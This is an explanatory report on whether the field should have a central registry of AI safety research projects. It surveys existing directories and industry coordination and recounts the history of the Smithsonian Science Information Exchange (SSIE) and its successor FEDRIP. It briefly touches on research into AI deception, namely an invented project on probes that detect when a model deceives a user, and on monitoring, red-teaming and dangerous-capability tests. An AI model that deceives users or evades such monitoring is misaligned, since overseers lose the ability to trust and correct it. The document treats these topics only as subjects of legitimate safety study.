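# Registries of AI safety research projects

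## What is a registry of research projects, and what would one for AI safety contain?

A registry of AI safety research projects would be a central index of who is working on which safety problem, across companies, universities, non-profit groups and governments. Researchers would enter a project while the work was still going on, perhaps a year or more before any paper appeared. Medicine already does something similar with clinical trials. Whether a registry would suit AI safety depends a good deal on what the field consists of and what people would have to report.

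### What AI safety research covers, and who does it

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts the technical work into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how severe and how likely a harm is, for instance by testing how well a model can find flaws in software. Development research looks for ways to build systems that do what their designers specified. Control covers monitoring systems and intervening once they are in use. The 2026 edition added the fourth area, societal resilience, which includes repairing vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

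Others define the field more narrowly. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, covers only technical work against large unintended harms and excludes misuse and policy. Yet it includes a heading for tests of whether models have dangerous knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, which is clearly a concern about misuse. The founders of a registry would have to settle such border cases first, because researchers need to know whether a project counts before they can report it.

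Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), probably employ the largest safety teams. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on adjusting models' behaviour to make them safer, most of them in industry. University researchers often lack the computing power to work on large models, so the non-profit Center for AI Safety lends them a cluster of 80 specialised processors for free, according to its *Compute Cluster* page. Other non-profits do their own research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected safety papers from organisations including METR, Redwood Research and Palisade Research. Governments became involved more recently. The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to The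 Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year.

These groups overlap. In February 2026 the UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund stood at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A single study can therefore be led by a university and funded by both a government and a company.

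### What a project registry is, and what it is not

A registry is a central database of standard information about a class of things, such as drugs, companies or radioactive sources. A project registry lists research projects, planned or under way, in a common format. Each project has a record that gives its title, people, aim, method, dates, funder and status. Most records would describe research in progress, meaning work that has begun but has not been published.

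Most existing proposals for AI registries are for model registries, which are government lists of AI models and their developers. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) proposed requiring developers to register any model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then the leading system. Developers would disclose the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, which would keep the details confidential. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

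A year later, a group that again included Hadfield proposed a longer design in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Developers would register a model before its public release, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include the computing power used in training, the security measures around the model, and the results of any safety tests the developer had chosen to run. A company that failed to register would pay a fine, preferably a percentage of its annual turnover, and business customers would have to check that the models they used were registered. McKernon and colleagues attached no licence or safety standard to registration because they considered the science of testing too immature to support one.

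Each entry in a model registry describes a model, and a great deal of safety research never produces one. Suppose a team is studying whether a chatbot will help a beginner write malicious software. A project registry would record that the team is at work, what it hopes to find out, and when it expects to finish. A model registry might include the answer in the chatbot's entry, once the test was over and the developer was ready to release. An incident database collects harms and near misses, so it would hold nothing on the subject until somebody used the chatbot to do damage, or nearly did. An index of publications would include the study if the team published it. Arb Research works this way, using only public information, and acknowledges that its picture is incomplete by an unknown amount. Preregistration means filing the question and method before the results are known, chiefly to guard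 against publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published while null or negative ones are not. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the idea of doing this for AI safety.

The categories can merge. A record that describes the method closely enough, and that the team files early enough, doubles as a preregistration.

### The choices that define a registry

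Registries could differ widely depending on a few decisions, the first of which is who must report. A legislature could require frontier developers to report, as the model-registry proposals would. A funder could make registration a condition of its grants, which would be simpler but would miss all the research that companies fund themselves. Reporting could also be voluntary.

A registry also has to define when a project should be entered. Investigators must register a clinical trial before they enrol participants, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2024). AI research has no equally clear starting point, since a researcher may try an idea and drop it within days. Early registration gives other teams the most warning, but it also creates many records of projects that never produce results.

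Medicine again offers a benchmark for the amount of detail. The World Health Organization (WHO) counts a clinical trial as fully registered only if 24 items appear in the register. The list has tended to grow, and WHO's *The Trial Registration Data Set (TRDS) has been expanded* (2017) added four items, including the completion date and a summary of results. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes a proposal at the far extreme. Under *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scheme for a deal between the United States and China, everyone could see nearly everything that any AI researcher could see, down to training code and model designs. That would cover much more than safety work and reveal much more than an index does.

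*Plan A* also addresses who may read the entries. McKernon and colleagues give nearly the opposite answer. Only approved officials would read the entries, though the public could look up whether a given model was registered. Tiered access is a middle option that lets different readers see different parts of a record. For example, the public might see a project's title, and other safety researchers might see its method.

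A registry could be run by one central office or spread across several bodies. WHO's worldwide platform for trials takes no direct registrations; according to PAHO, it compiles standard data from separate registries. McKernon and colleagues prefer a government agency with little outsourcing, partly so that officials acquire expertise and partly because private assessors can have conflicts of interest, as credit-rating firms did before the 2008 crash. An industry body could also run the registry. Several large developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit to which they belong, although Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the public knows very little about how the exchange works.

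Finally, registries differ in whether anyone checks the entries. *Compliance of clinical trial registries*, a survey of 21 trial registries between 2005 and 2007, suggests that specifying a common format is not enough to make registries follow it. Among the 11 registries that gave guidelines for registration, the median set of guidelines covered 14 of the 20 items that WHO then specified, and the poorest covered six. These figures are old, and six registries improved markedly during the survey. But the gaps were in the registries' own instructions, so they are separate from any items that researchers left blank.

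### A sample record and three invented projects

The record below describes an invented study, project A, in which a university team tries to interpret a model's internal workings. Most of its fields follow the WHO list, with models and computing power in place of patients and treatments. The "Route to safety" line is based on the "theory of change" in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the website of the Arb Research survey, where entries on research areas also include names and an estimate of staff.

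| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | ASR-2026-0417 |
| Other identifiers | Funder's grant number; university project number |
| Registered; last updated | 12 January 2026; 3 August 2026 |
| Public title | Can a model's internal signals show when it is deceiving a user? |
| Technical title | Transfer of linear deception probes across open-weight language models |
| Lead and institution | H. Lindqvist, Department of Computer Science, Northmoor University |
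| Team | One lecturer and two doctoral students |
| Contact | Departmental email address |
| Funder | Public research council; a non-profit group lends computing time |
| Aim | To learn whether a lie detector built for one model works on another |
| Route to safety | Outside auditors could check a new model without building a detector from scratch |
| Method | Train small classifiers ("probes") on one model's internal activity during honest and dishonest answers, then apply them unchanged to three other models |
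| Models and computing power | Four models that anyone may download; about 6,000 processor-hours |
| Start; expected end | 2 February 2026; 29 January 2027 |
| Status | Under way |
| Results | None yet |
| Sharing of code and data | Public on completion |
| Who may read this record | Everyone |

Nothing here would embarrass anyone, and another group with the same plan could write to Lindqvist before spending money on computing. The project's identifier may be among the more important fields. An example in SPIRIT, a set of guidelines for trial protocols, shows a 2010 trial with a main registration number and four others, at least two of them from other registries. A safety project with three backers could likewise appear in three lists, and without a shared identifier a reader would count it three times.

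In Project B, a frontier developer wants to know before release whether its new model helps people do dangerous biology. It runs an uplift study, which measures how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. Volunteers without training in biology draw up plans for a hazardous laboratory task, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine, and specialists grade the plans. The company pays for the study itself and does not intend to publish it. It could easily fill in the dates and the funder in a registry, but the method and results would be harder to disclose, and even the model's existence may be a trade secret.

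In project C, a government institute tests a developer's unreleased model for its ability to break into computer networks. The staff might be willing to register their work, but a confidentiality agreement forbids the institute to name the model or release its findings without the developer's consent. Similar testing happens in practice. The Indian Express reports that the UK institute received access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that the company withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities, and that the institute's testers pass the weaknesses they find to the companies concerned.

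### The claims at issue

Supporters of an index say that it would help researchers coordinate. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven’t seen*, a forum post, calls for a live database of open questions and of how many people are working on each proposed remedy. Felstead lists avoiding redundant work as one reason for developers to share their methods. These arguments rest on plausibility, and the preregistration note introduces the same argument with the word "hypothetically". The benefit is easiest to picture for project A, where the team has nothing to hide, but it might be larger for project B if several developers are each privately designing much the same biology test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts certain risk evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors can share without giving up much.

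A second claim is that a registry would help governments and the public oversee developers. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only the companies knew what they were building "or what safety tests they are performing". A model registry would partly address this, because developers would submit their test results when they release a model. But it might well miss tests that a company planned and never ran, or began and quietly abandoned. If the company had to register each testing project at the outset, an official could later ask what became of it.

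An objection to both is that a registry would expose sensitive work. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information, and McKernon and colleagues see several in a model registry alone, including the results of capability tests and the identities of people with access to a model, who could become targets. Leaving out the dangerous records might not help, because harmless records can reveal something sensitive when combined, which is called aggregation risk. If project C's record omitted the model's name, a rival could still infer from the date and the institute that some developer had a powerful system close to release. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the further concern that a novice could find hazardous research directions by looking for the topics missing from a thorough index. Its author suspects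 that this argument proves too much, since it would count against any clear map of the field.

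## Which lists of AI safety work exist today, and what do they leave out?

As of late 2026, no organisation appears to run a central registry of AI safety projects, and no government, company or funder appears to have formally proposed one. A small or private registry could exist unnoticed. The public can see a few informal suggestions, one rough prototype, and several lists that each cover part of the field.

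### Suggestions and prototypes

The idea has circulated on internet forums since at least March 2022, when readers were discussing the post *There should be an AI safety project board*. The post suggested that funders might pay anyone willing and able to set up such a board. Jamie Bernardi commented that the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals already kept a list of possible final projects for its participants, which he saw as a prototype. He added that the list was meant for building skills and testing whether the work suited people, and had little to do with cutting-edge research. Newcomers can use a list like that to find something to try, but established teams need to know what other teams have already started.

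*More AI safety research and project ideas I haven’t seen* describes much the same gap. It considers a map of organisations, a feed that uses AI to summarise and tag new work, and a set of tree diagrams, and concludes that none combines research questions with up-to-date progress on each. It suggests that AI could do most of the collecting and updating.

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* is the only source that weighs the drawbacks in any detail, and it comes down against the scheme. According to the post, the database would need competent reviewers, who probably have better things to do, and wide support from researchers, who might not give it. It prefers cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up failed experiments. The post is a short note rather than a study, and its scheme is more demanding than a plain index because it would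 pair registration with a journal that guaranteed publication.

The website *Projects Directory* looks most like a working registry. It lists 16 AI safety projects, each with a status, a short description, a lead researcher, an institution and some topic labels. However, it seems to be a test version, and the entries may be sample data. Two projects are labeled "Academic" although they describe well-known lines of work at Anthropic, which is a company.

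A registry also doesn't seem to rank high among the field's stated priorities, at least in security. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most to protect AI systems. A trusted channel for sharing threats and incidents ranked second for importance, and an open collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for value for money. A registry of projects was not among the ten most important areas. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or monitoring, but this seems unlikely to have kept a registry off the list.

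### The public lists

The best-known directory is the map at AISafety.com, maintained by Alignment Ecosystem Development. The version of 25 March 2026 has roughly 300 entries, including research groups, funders, training courses, newsletters and podcasts. Each entry has a category and a sentence or two of description. All of Anthropic's safety research shares a single entry, and some individual researchers have an entry of their own. According to *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven’t seen*, the map also has a "graveyard" for efforts that have ended, which most directories lack. Readers can use the map to find groups and whom to contact, but they would have to ask each group what it is working on.

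*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in Arb Research's yearly series, gets closer to the research itself. Its compilers processed every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, every post on the specialist site Alignment Forum and a year's worth of Twitter. They sorted about 800 links by developer and by line of research. For many lines of research, they also give the reasoning behind the work, some of the people involved, the main critics, the funders and an estimate of how many people work on it. They spent only about two hours on each entry and say they specialize in almost none of the subjects. They tried to include early-stage work but admit that they mostly ended up with work that somebody could already write a paper about, whereas a registry would be most useful before that point.

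Collections of papers have the same limitation, and they are often out of date by the time anyone can use them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* assembled 1,780 safety papers for an analysis published in 2026, but stopped collecting on 9 July 2025. AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference, so the compilers added papers by hand from 35 research groups and individual authors, including preprints on their websites.

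A database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead lists measures for reducing AI risk. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 of these measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of them. They sorted nearly all the measures into 23 groups, covering topics such as board oversight, whistleblower protection and methods for making models follow human intentions. Each entry has an identifier, a name and a description, but no field for who, if anyone, is working on the measure. A funder could use the database to see what people have recommended, but not which recommendations nobody has taken up.

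The MIT work contains two warnings for anyone building a registry. Saeri and colleagues found that the documents used "red teaming", which roughly means attacking a system to find its faults, for different activities carried out by different people. Two teams could therefore enter the same words in a registry for unrelated work, or describe the same work in words that no search would connect. The researchers also tried using language models to extract the measures, but the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted items, so people had to do the extraction. Newer models may well do better. But reading 13 public documents is a fairly easy version of the task, so the result is somewhat discouraging for the idea that AI could maintain a live database of the whole field with little supervision.

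Grant lists resemble a registry more than any of these, because a funder usually pays for work that has not happened yet. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and probably the field's largest philanthropic backer, publishes many of its grants. The UK AI Security Institute lists the projects that its Alignment Project funds. A team planning similar work could learn from such a list that someone had a head start of a year or more. But each list covers only one funder and uses that funder's own format, and a grant for an organisation's general running costs may not name a project. An entry also records what the funder agreed to support, which may differ from what the researchers are doing a year later. These lists also leave out work that companies fund themselves.

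| List | Maker | What an entry describes | Size | Latest version or cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com map | Alignment Ecosystem Development | An organisation, course, funder or publication | About 300 entries | March 2026 |
| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Arb Research | A developer or a line of research, with examples | About 800 links | 2025 |
| Papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* | Two academic researchers | A published paper or preprint | 1,780 papers | July 2025 |
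| Mitigation database of Saeri and colleagues | MIT FutureTech and partners | A proposed safety measure | 831 measures | December 2025 |
| Alignment Project awards | UK AI Security Institute | A funded project | 60 in the first round | February 2026 |
| Other grant lists | Individual funders | A grant | Varies | Varies |

Of the three invented projects in the previous section, only project A, the university study of lie detection, would be likely to appear on any of these lists while it was under way, and only if its funder published the award. Project B, the developer's private biology test, would never appear. Project C, the government's test of an unreleased model, would never appear either, because the institute's own staff run it without a grant.

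### Work inside the companies

Nobody outside the frontier developers knows how much safety research they leave unpublished, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* allows a rough comparison of two areas. The routine adjustment of models' behaviour happens mostly in companies and has the 500 or more staff mentioned earlier. Unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, is more widely spread, and the review estimates that it has 10 to 50 staff. The review lists 18 examples of published work for each area, although the first has at least ten times the staff.

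The difference is large enough to suggest that lists based on publications cover companies' work much less well than everyone else's. That ratio doesn't measure secrecy, though, because the review lists only "some outputs", the staff figures are guesses, and people who adjust commercial models spend much of their time on product engineering that nobody would enter in a research registry.

The review names 13 safety teams at Anthropic and gives 21 examples of the company's published work, fewer than two per team. For two of the teams, the compilers put a question mark in place of the leader's name. If people who survey the field every year are unsure who runs a team, they are unlikely to know what experiments it has in progress. The review gives 14 examples for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and six for Meta. These are selections, so the counts don't show which company publishes the largest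 share of its research.

Companies also publish safety work outside papers. According to the review, OpenAI now puts much of its public safety work into system cards, which describe a particular model and its tests. OpenAI's cards run to about 60 pages, and a count of papers could miss dozens of experiments in a single card. Meta's safety work would be hard to count separately, because it is, according to the review, "integrated into" the company's research on making models more capable.

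Companies sometimes reveal that they have given up on or scaled back a line of research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into simpler parts. The team also announced that it was giving the method lower priority, so other teams could reconsider their plans. Such notices now depend on a team's willingness to write up disappointing results, but a registry with a status field would make them routine.

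### What developers tell one another

Competing AI companies may know more about each other's safety work than the public does. Their main channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded and Amazon and Meta later joined. It runs a fund for independent safety research and, since March 2025, a voluntary agreement under which members exchange information. Felstead considers the Forum useful for agreeing on broad principles and sharing some information, but thinks deeper technical cooperation requires companies to deal with one another directly. Members may already use the Forum to tell each other about planned research, but outsiders can't know whether they do. Such exchanges would not benefit universities, non-profits or developers outside the membership, including xAI.

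The clearest example of direct cooperation came in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two direct competitors, ran safety tests on each other's models and each published its findings. Felstead explains that a rival with different tests may find faults that a developer's own tests miss. Both companies called the exercise a pilot.

The joint testing by OpenAI and Anthropic is a limited substitute for a registry. It involved only two companies and produced reports after the testing was over, so other developers had no systematic way to learn of the plan and avoid designing the same tests. It also shows how an index of publications can mislead. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists one report under OpenAI and the other under Anthropic, without the shared record number that would identify them as parts of a single project.

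Felstead describes several other ways developers could work together, including reporting accidents to one another, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The closest to a registry is an exchange of methods and measures. This may not prevent duplicate work, because a company can share a method after finishing with it. To avoid developing the same method, two teams would have to talk earlier, while the idea is still valuable to a competitor.

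### The planned standards body

In September 2026 the three leading American developers went further and began planning a joint institution. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-wide standards body in July, with backing from the US government (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking privately before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the companies had been cooperating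 for several weeks and compared this with airlines' and manufacturers' long collaboration on aviation safety (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Nearly everything known about the plan comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Next Web repeated the main points in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) but said it had not verified them. According to that article, SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win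 enough support within the administration. SAFA would therefore start without a government supervisor, and nobody has said what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

The fullest public description of SAFA's duties is in Chinese, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists support for outside testing of models before release, rules for reporting safety and security incidents, a system for accrediting auditors, and work on how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. None of these would require a developer to disclose a research project at its start or to report dropping one.

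The plan could still change. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that already tests models. ETV Bharat reports complaints within the industry that the office lacks the money and expertise to do this. If SAFA collected incident reports in a common format, it could add a list of research projects with fairly little extra work, but it would first need the right members, and membership is also undecided. According to 李, Meta and many developers of openly available models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the founders could use the standards to keep competitors out. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The reported duties all concern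 companies that build models, so a university group or a small non-profit would have no clear place in SAFA either.

SAFA does not seem to have launched by early December 2026, but governments and companies have made other promises about disclosure. By mid-November, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had backed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. The signatories agreed to disclose the abilities, limitations and risks of their most advanced models and to allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

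Google and Meta have, however, signed the Trump administration's separate AI accord, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the administration met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models, and to aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance a month later. The published milestones do not include a list of safety research in progress, although the auditors may come across some of it while examining the models.

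## What became of earlier registers of research in progress?

From 1949 until the early 1980s, the United States had a central register of research in progress that eventually covered nearly every field of science. Its records resembled the sample record for project A, and researchers and officials could ask its staff who was working on a given subject. The register, later named the Smithsonian Science Information Exchange (SSIE), is probably the closest anyone has come to a full-scale trial of such a system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined it repeatedly in the 1970s and described in detail what went wrong.

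### A clearing house for unfinished studies

According to GAO's *Federal Materials Research and Development* (1975), SSIE began as an informal arrangement among five or six agencies that funded medical research, which agreed to report their current projects to a shared clearing house. It added the other life sciences in 1953 and the physical and social sciences around 1960. Kreysa's *SSIE* (1972) described it as the only single source of information on 80,000 to 100,000 unpublished projects a year. The total reached about 119,000 in the 1974 fiscal year, partly because agencies had been persuaded to report their contracts separately instead of lumping them together.

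The agency that funded or carried out a project usually filed the record, so researchers had little to do with it. The one-page form, called the Notice of Research Project, had fields for the title, investigators, institution, funder, dates, budget and a summary of the work, but none for results. Half of the reports in 1976 arrived on magnetic tape and a quarter on standard forms, according to *Management of Federal Materials Research Should Be Improved* (1978) by Elmer Staats, the head of GAO. The rest came in as annual reports, press releases and other documents, which SSIE's scientists had to turn into records, at some risk of changing the researcher's meaning. The federal energy research agency once sent 14 publications, from which the staff extracted 712 projects.

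Customers could ask for projects by any combination of subject, investigator, funder and place, and the staff ran the search and sent back the results. In a GAO survey of government scientists, the few who had used SSIE reported waiting 18 days on average. Older records were harder to get because by 1975 SSIE had moved everything from 1973 and earlier to microfilm. Keeping a single year's records on disc would have cost about $20,000 a year. The move made it expensive to trace how a field had changed or to find out what had become of an unpublished project.

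Some funders used the register heavily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, used to submit more than 20,000 investigators' names a year while it reviewed grant applications, partly to see how much other work the applicants had. That use fell sharply after SSIE began charging for searches in 1968. The Navy made substantial changes to its energy research after seeing what SSIE had compiled, even though the Defense Department had its own register. Both agencies used the register to decide what to fund. Supporters of an AI safety registry more often imagine a slightly different use, in which two research teams discover each other.

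### Missing and outdated records

In 1972 GAO found that many agencies made little use of SSIE because its records were incomplete and out of date. SSIE could not improve the records because the same agencies were not sending it enough information. GAO still considered this true in 1975.

By 1978 SSIE was receiving records for about 80% of federal research projects, but coverage varied widely between agencies. NASA and the energy agency each reported only about 37% of their projects. The Environmental Protection Agency's reports dropped from 2,750 in 1975 to 510 in June 1977, then recovered to more than 1,700 by the end of that year, after GAO asked about them. The speed of the recovery suggests that the agency could have reported most of its work all along but had not made reporting a priority.

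Many of the records that did arrive were of little use. Staats judged that only a fraction were current and gave full details of the funding and the work. NASA's records included 1,500 university projects without descriptions of the research. State agricultural research centres reported to the Department of Agriculture once a year, and the department usually took another six months to pass their reports on. A record could therefore be two years old by the time SSIE listed the project as ongoing. With that delay, project A, which is due to last a year, would have finished before anyone could look it up.

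In Staats's view, agencies reported poorly because they gained nothing from entering their own projects, which they already knew about, and benefited only from retrieving other agencies' records. Each agency could leave the work to the others, but doing so made the register less useful to the rest. The best reporters tended to be agencies that already kept a computerised list for their own purposes and could send SSIE a copy of the tape. Those that had to write records specially, including NASA and the energy agency, called it a costly burden.

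SSIE also made mistakes. Some searches were so broad that customers paid for much irrelevant material, while others returned little except the customer's own projects. SSIE could exclude an agency's own projects from a search, which would have lowered the fee, but it had never told customers this in writing. Staats thought it had not been aggressive in looking for records outside the federal government. SSIE's president, David Hersey, replied that it lacked the money, and pointed to a recent cut of $200,000, about a tenth of its federal funding. That was a reasonable explanation for the missing records, but a letter telling customers about the lower fee would have cost very little.

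### The gap in industry

Private companies paid for about 40% of American research and development in 1976, but SSIE had records of only about 400 to 600 industrial projects. Companies that reported typically sent one or two a year. When GAO contacted 27 companies and trade associations about research on materials such as metals and plastics, only one company and two associations were willing to give SSIE information on individual projects. The associations would generally name broad areas of research, but would not describe unfinished work for fear of giving away an advantage.

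This was a small inquiry in a different industry, and GAO did not claim that the 27 were a representative sample. Still, the companies' worry would probably apply at least as strongly to frontier developers, which are few, compete closely and hire one another's staff. The lists described in the previous section are weakest on work inside companies, and SSIE's experience suggests that inviting companies to register would do little to change this.

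Two efforts tried to get around the problem by asking companies for less. A government committee on materials won a promise of help from the Industrial Research Institute, an association of companies with laboratories, but the committee's officials accepted that they would get no data on individual projects and no names of the companies involved. SSIE ran a trial on isotope research to show that it could collect some information from companies even when they could not release details of their projects. A government might learn from such summaries that industry was neglecting a subject, but they would be much less useful to a researcher, who would not know whom to call. If the developer in project B reported on these terms, readers would learn that somebody in industry was testing models for dangerous biology, but not which company, or how.

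### What compulsion achieved

Reporting to SSIE was compulsory for one subject, water research. The Water Resources Research Act of 1964 required a central catalogue of current and planned water research, and President Johnson chose SSIE to keep it. Every federal agency that did such research had to supply information. By 1978 SSIE was receiving data on virtually all federal water research projects, compared with about 80% of other federal research projects. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *National Materials Research and Development Capability*, Staats (1978) used this contrast to argue that Congress should do the same for materials research.

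The contrast is fairly good evidence that a legal duty improves coverage, but water also differed in other ways. The Interior Department's water research office worked closely with SSIE and received a catalogue of projects from it every year, so agencies could see that somebody was using their records. In 1975, more than half of the requests to SSIE's earth sciences branch were about water and related subjects. Even with the legal duty, some agencies sent water records that were late or lacked detail.

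The law also apparently excluded research on water pollution, because a separate statute governed pollution. GAO reported in 1976 that agencies needed to coordinate pollution research better to avoid duplicating it. Similarly, a compulsory registry of AI safety research could miss project B if its legal definition excluded misuse.

GAO spent most of the decade asking for wider compulsory reporting. In 1972 it recommended that the White House budget office decide whether the government needed SSIE and, if so, make all agencies report to it. The budget office answered that voluntary reporting was sufficient and asked for another study. The consultants who did the study concluded that SSIE's benefits exceeded its costs many times over and advised the government to require agencies to use it, but the budget office did not act. GAO called for compulsory reporting of federal materials research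 in 1975, and in 1978 it urged Congress to legislate if the budget office still did not act. By then, according to Staats, at least 15 studies in 17 years had established the value of SSIE and the need for compulsory reporting.

Those studies should be read with some caution, because their estimates of money saved came largely from users' guesses. The budget office's reluctance may also have been reasonable. It told GAO in 1978 that the government should work out what data it needed before choosing an organisation to hold them.

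SSIE closed a few years later. GAO's reports do not explain the closure, but they show that SSIE's position was weak. It was a private corporation under the Smithsonian's control. More than half of its income came from a yearly appropriation, and the rest came from fees and contracts. No agency had to deal with it except in water research. GAO had recommended in 1977 that the Smithsonian dissolve the corporation and absorb its work, and the budget office was considering moving it into a government department. The compulsory water records were probably the best part of the register, but they were not enough to keep it open.

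### The voluntary successor

In November 1983 the National Technical Information Service (NTIS), a Commerce Department agency that sold government reports, started a replacement called Federal Research in Progress (FEDRIP). It collected computer tapes from agencies and supplied them to commercial database companies, which charged the public for access. The system was cheap to run and received no appropriation. Participation was voluntary, and GAO's *Outlook for Expanding the Federal Research in Progress System* (1984) found that 28 of the 36 agencies that funded research did not report to it. The eight that did held about 27% of the federal research budget.

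FEDRIP started with fewer contributors than SSIE had kept. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had been two of SSIE's five largest sources of records, but neither reported to FEDRIP. The Defense Department refused on security grounds. The foundation had decided in 1981 that adapting its computer systems would be expensive and would not benefit their users, mainly its own programme managers and the universities.

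Part of the decline may be explained by a shift in work from the registry to the agencies. SSIE had about 100 employees and would accept almost anything, including a pile of publications. FEDRIP cost NTIS little to run because it required agencies to send finished records in a set format. That requirement excluded agencies such as the foundation, which did not have its project summaries on computer. The founders of an AI safety registry would face much the same choice between processing documents themselves and requiring finished records, although language models might now convert untidy documents far more cheaply than SSIE's scientists could.

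The 27% figure makes FEDRIP look emptier than it was, because the Defense Department alone accounted for about 65% of the research budget. FEDRIP held roughly 70,000 projects, compared with about 100,000 federal projects a year in SSIE's last years. Most of FEDRIP's projects came from the Department of Agriculture and NIH, so it may have been quite useful to somebody planning a study of crops or cancer. Its coverage of other agencies was much thinner. NASA had sent SSIE 2,200 projects in 1977 but had only about 600 in FEDRIP, though the two systems may have counted projects differently.

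GAO also doubted that a complete register would answer the question that had prompted its inquiry. Senator Lloyd Bentsen wanted to know how much the government was spending on particular technologies, such as new ceramics and biotechnology. None of the four largest contributors gave FEDRIP any funding figures, partly because they expected people to add them up incorrectly. A single basic research project might bear on several technologies, and each agency indexed its work with its own vocabulary. NIH maintained a list of 11,000 technical terms, revised it twice a year and attached an average of 14 terms to each project. AI safety has no agreed vocabulary of this kind, and the varied uses of "red teaming" that Saeri and colleagues found suggest that creating one would take some effort.

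Officials disagreed about whether the government needed a central register. A study that the White House science office commissioned in 1969 recommended separate agency databases with common standards, plus a central office to direct enquirers to the right one. In 1984 a presidential commission on government waste instead proposed requiring every agency to contribute to FEDRIP and consult it. GAO concluded that nobody had enough evidence to choose between these plans.

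The Defense and Energy departments and NASA had already arranged among themselves for direct access to one another's records of research in progress. This presumably helped their managers but did little for a university scientist without a government contract. The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges have the same limitation today.

The internet later weakened the case for selling government information. *The end of the National Technical Information Service* describes how the Commerce Department proposed closing NTIS in August 1999, arguing that agencies were now posting their reports online for free. NTIS survived, but funders could now publish lists of their projects without a clearing house, and several did.

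### Registers built from grants

NIH already kept a database of the projects it funded, called CRISP, and used it to produce the tapes for FEDRIP. It later replaced CRISP with RePORTER, which anyone can search online. The European Commission has a comparable service, CORDIS, for projects under the European Union's research programmes. Both have outlasted SSIE, probably in large part because they get their records from the grant process. Before a funder can pay a grant, it has to know who will do the work, what they propose, when they will start and how much they will receive, so publishing a record takes little extra effort. Researchers don't have to fill in a separate form, and they have a strong reason to supply the details because they want the grant.

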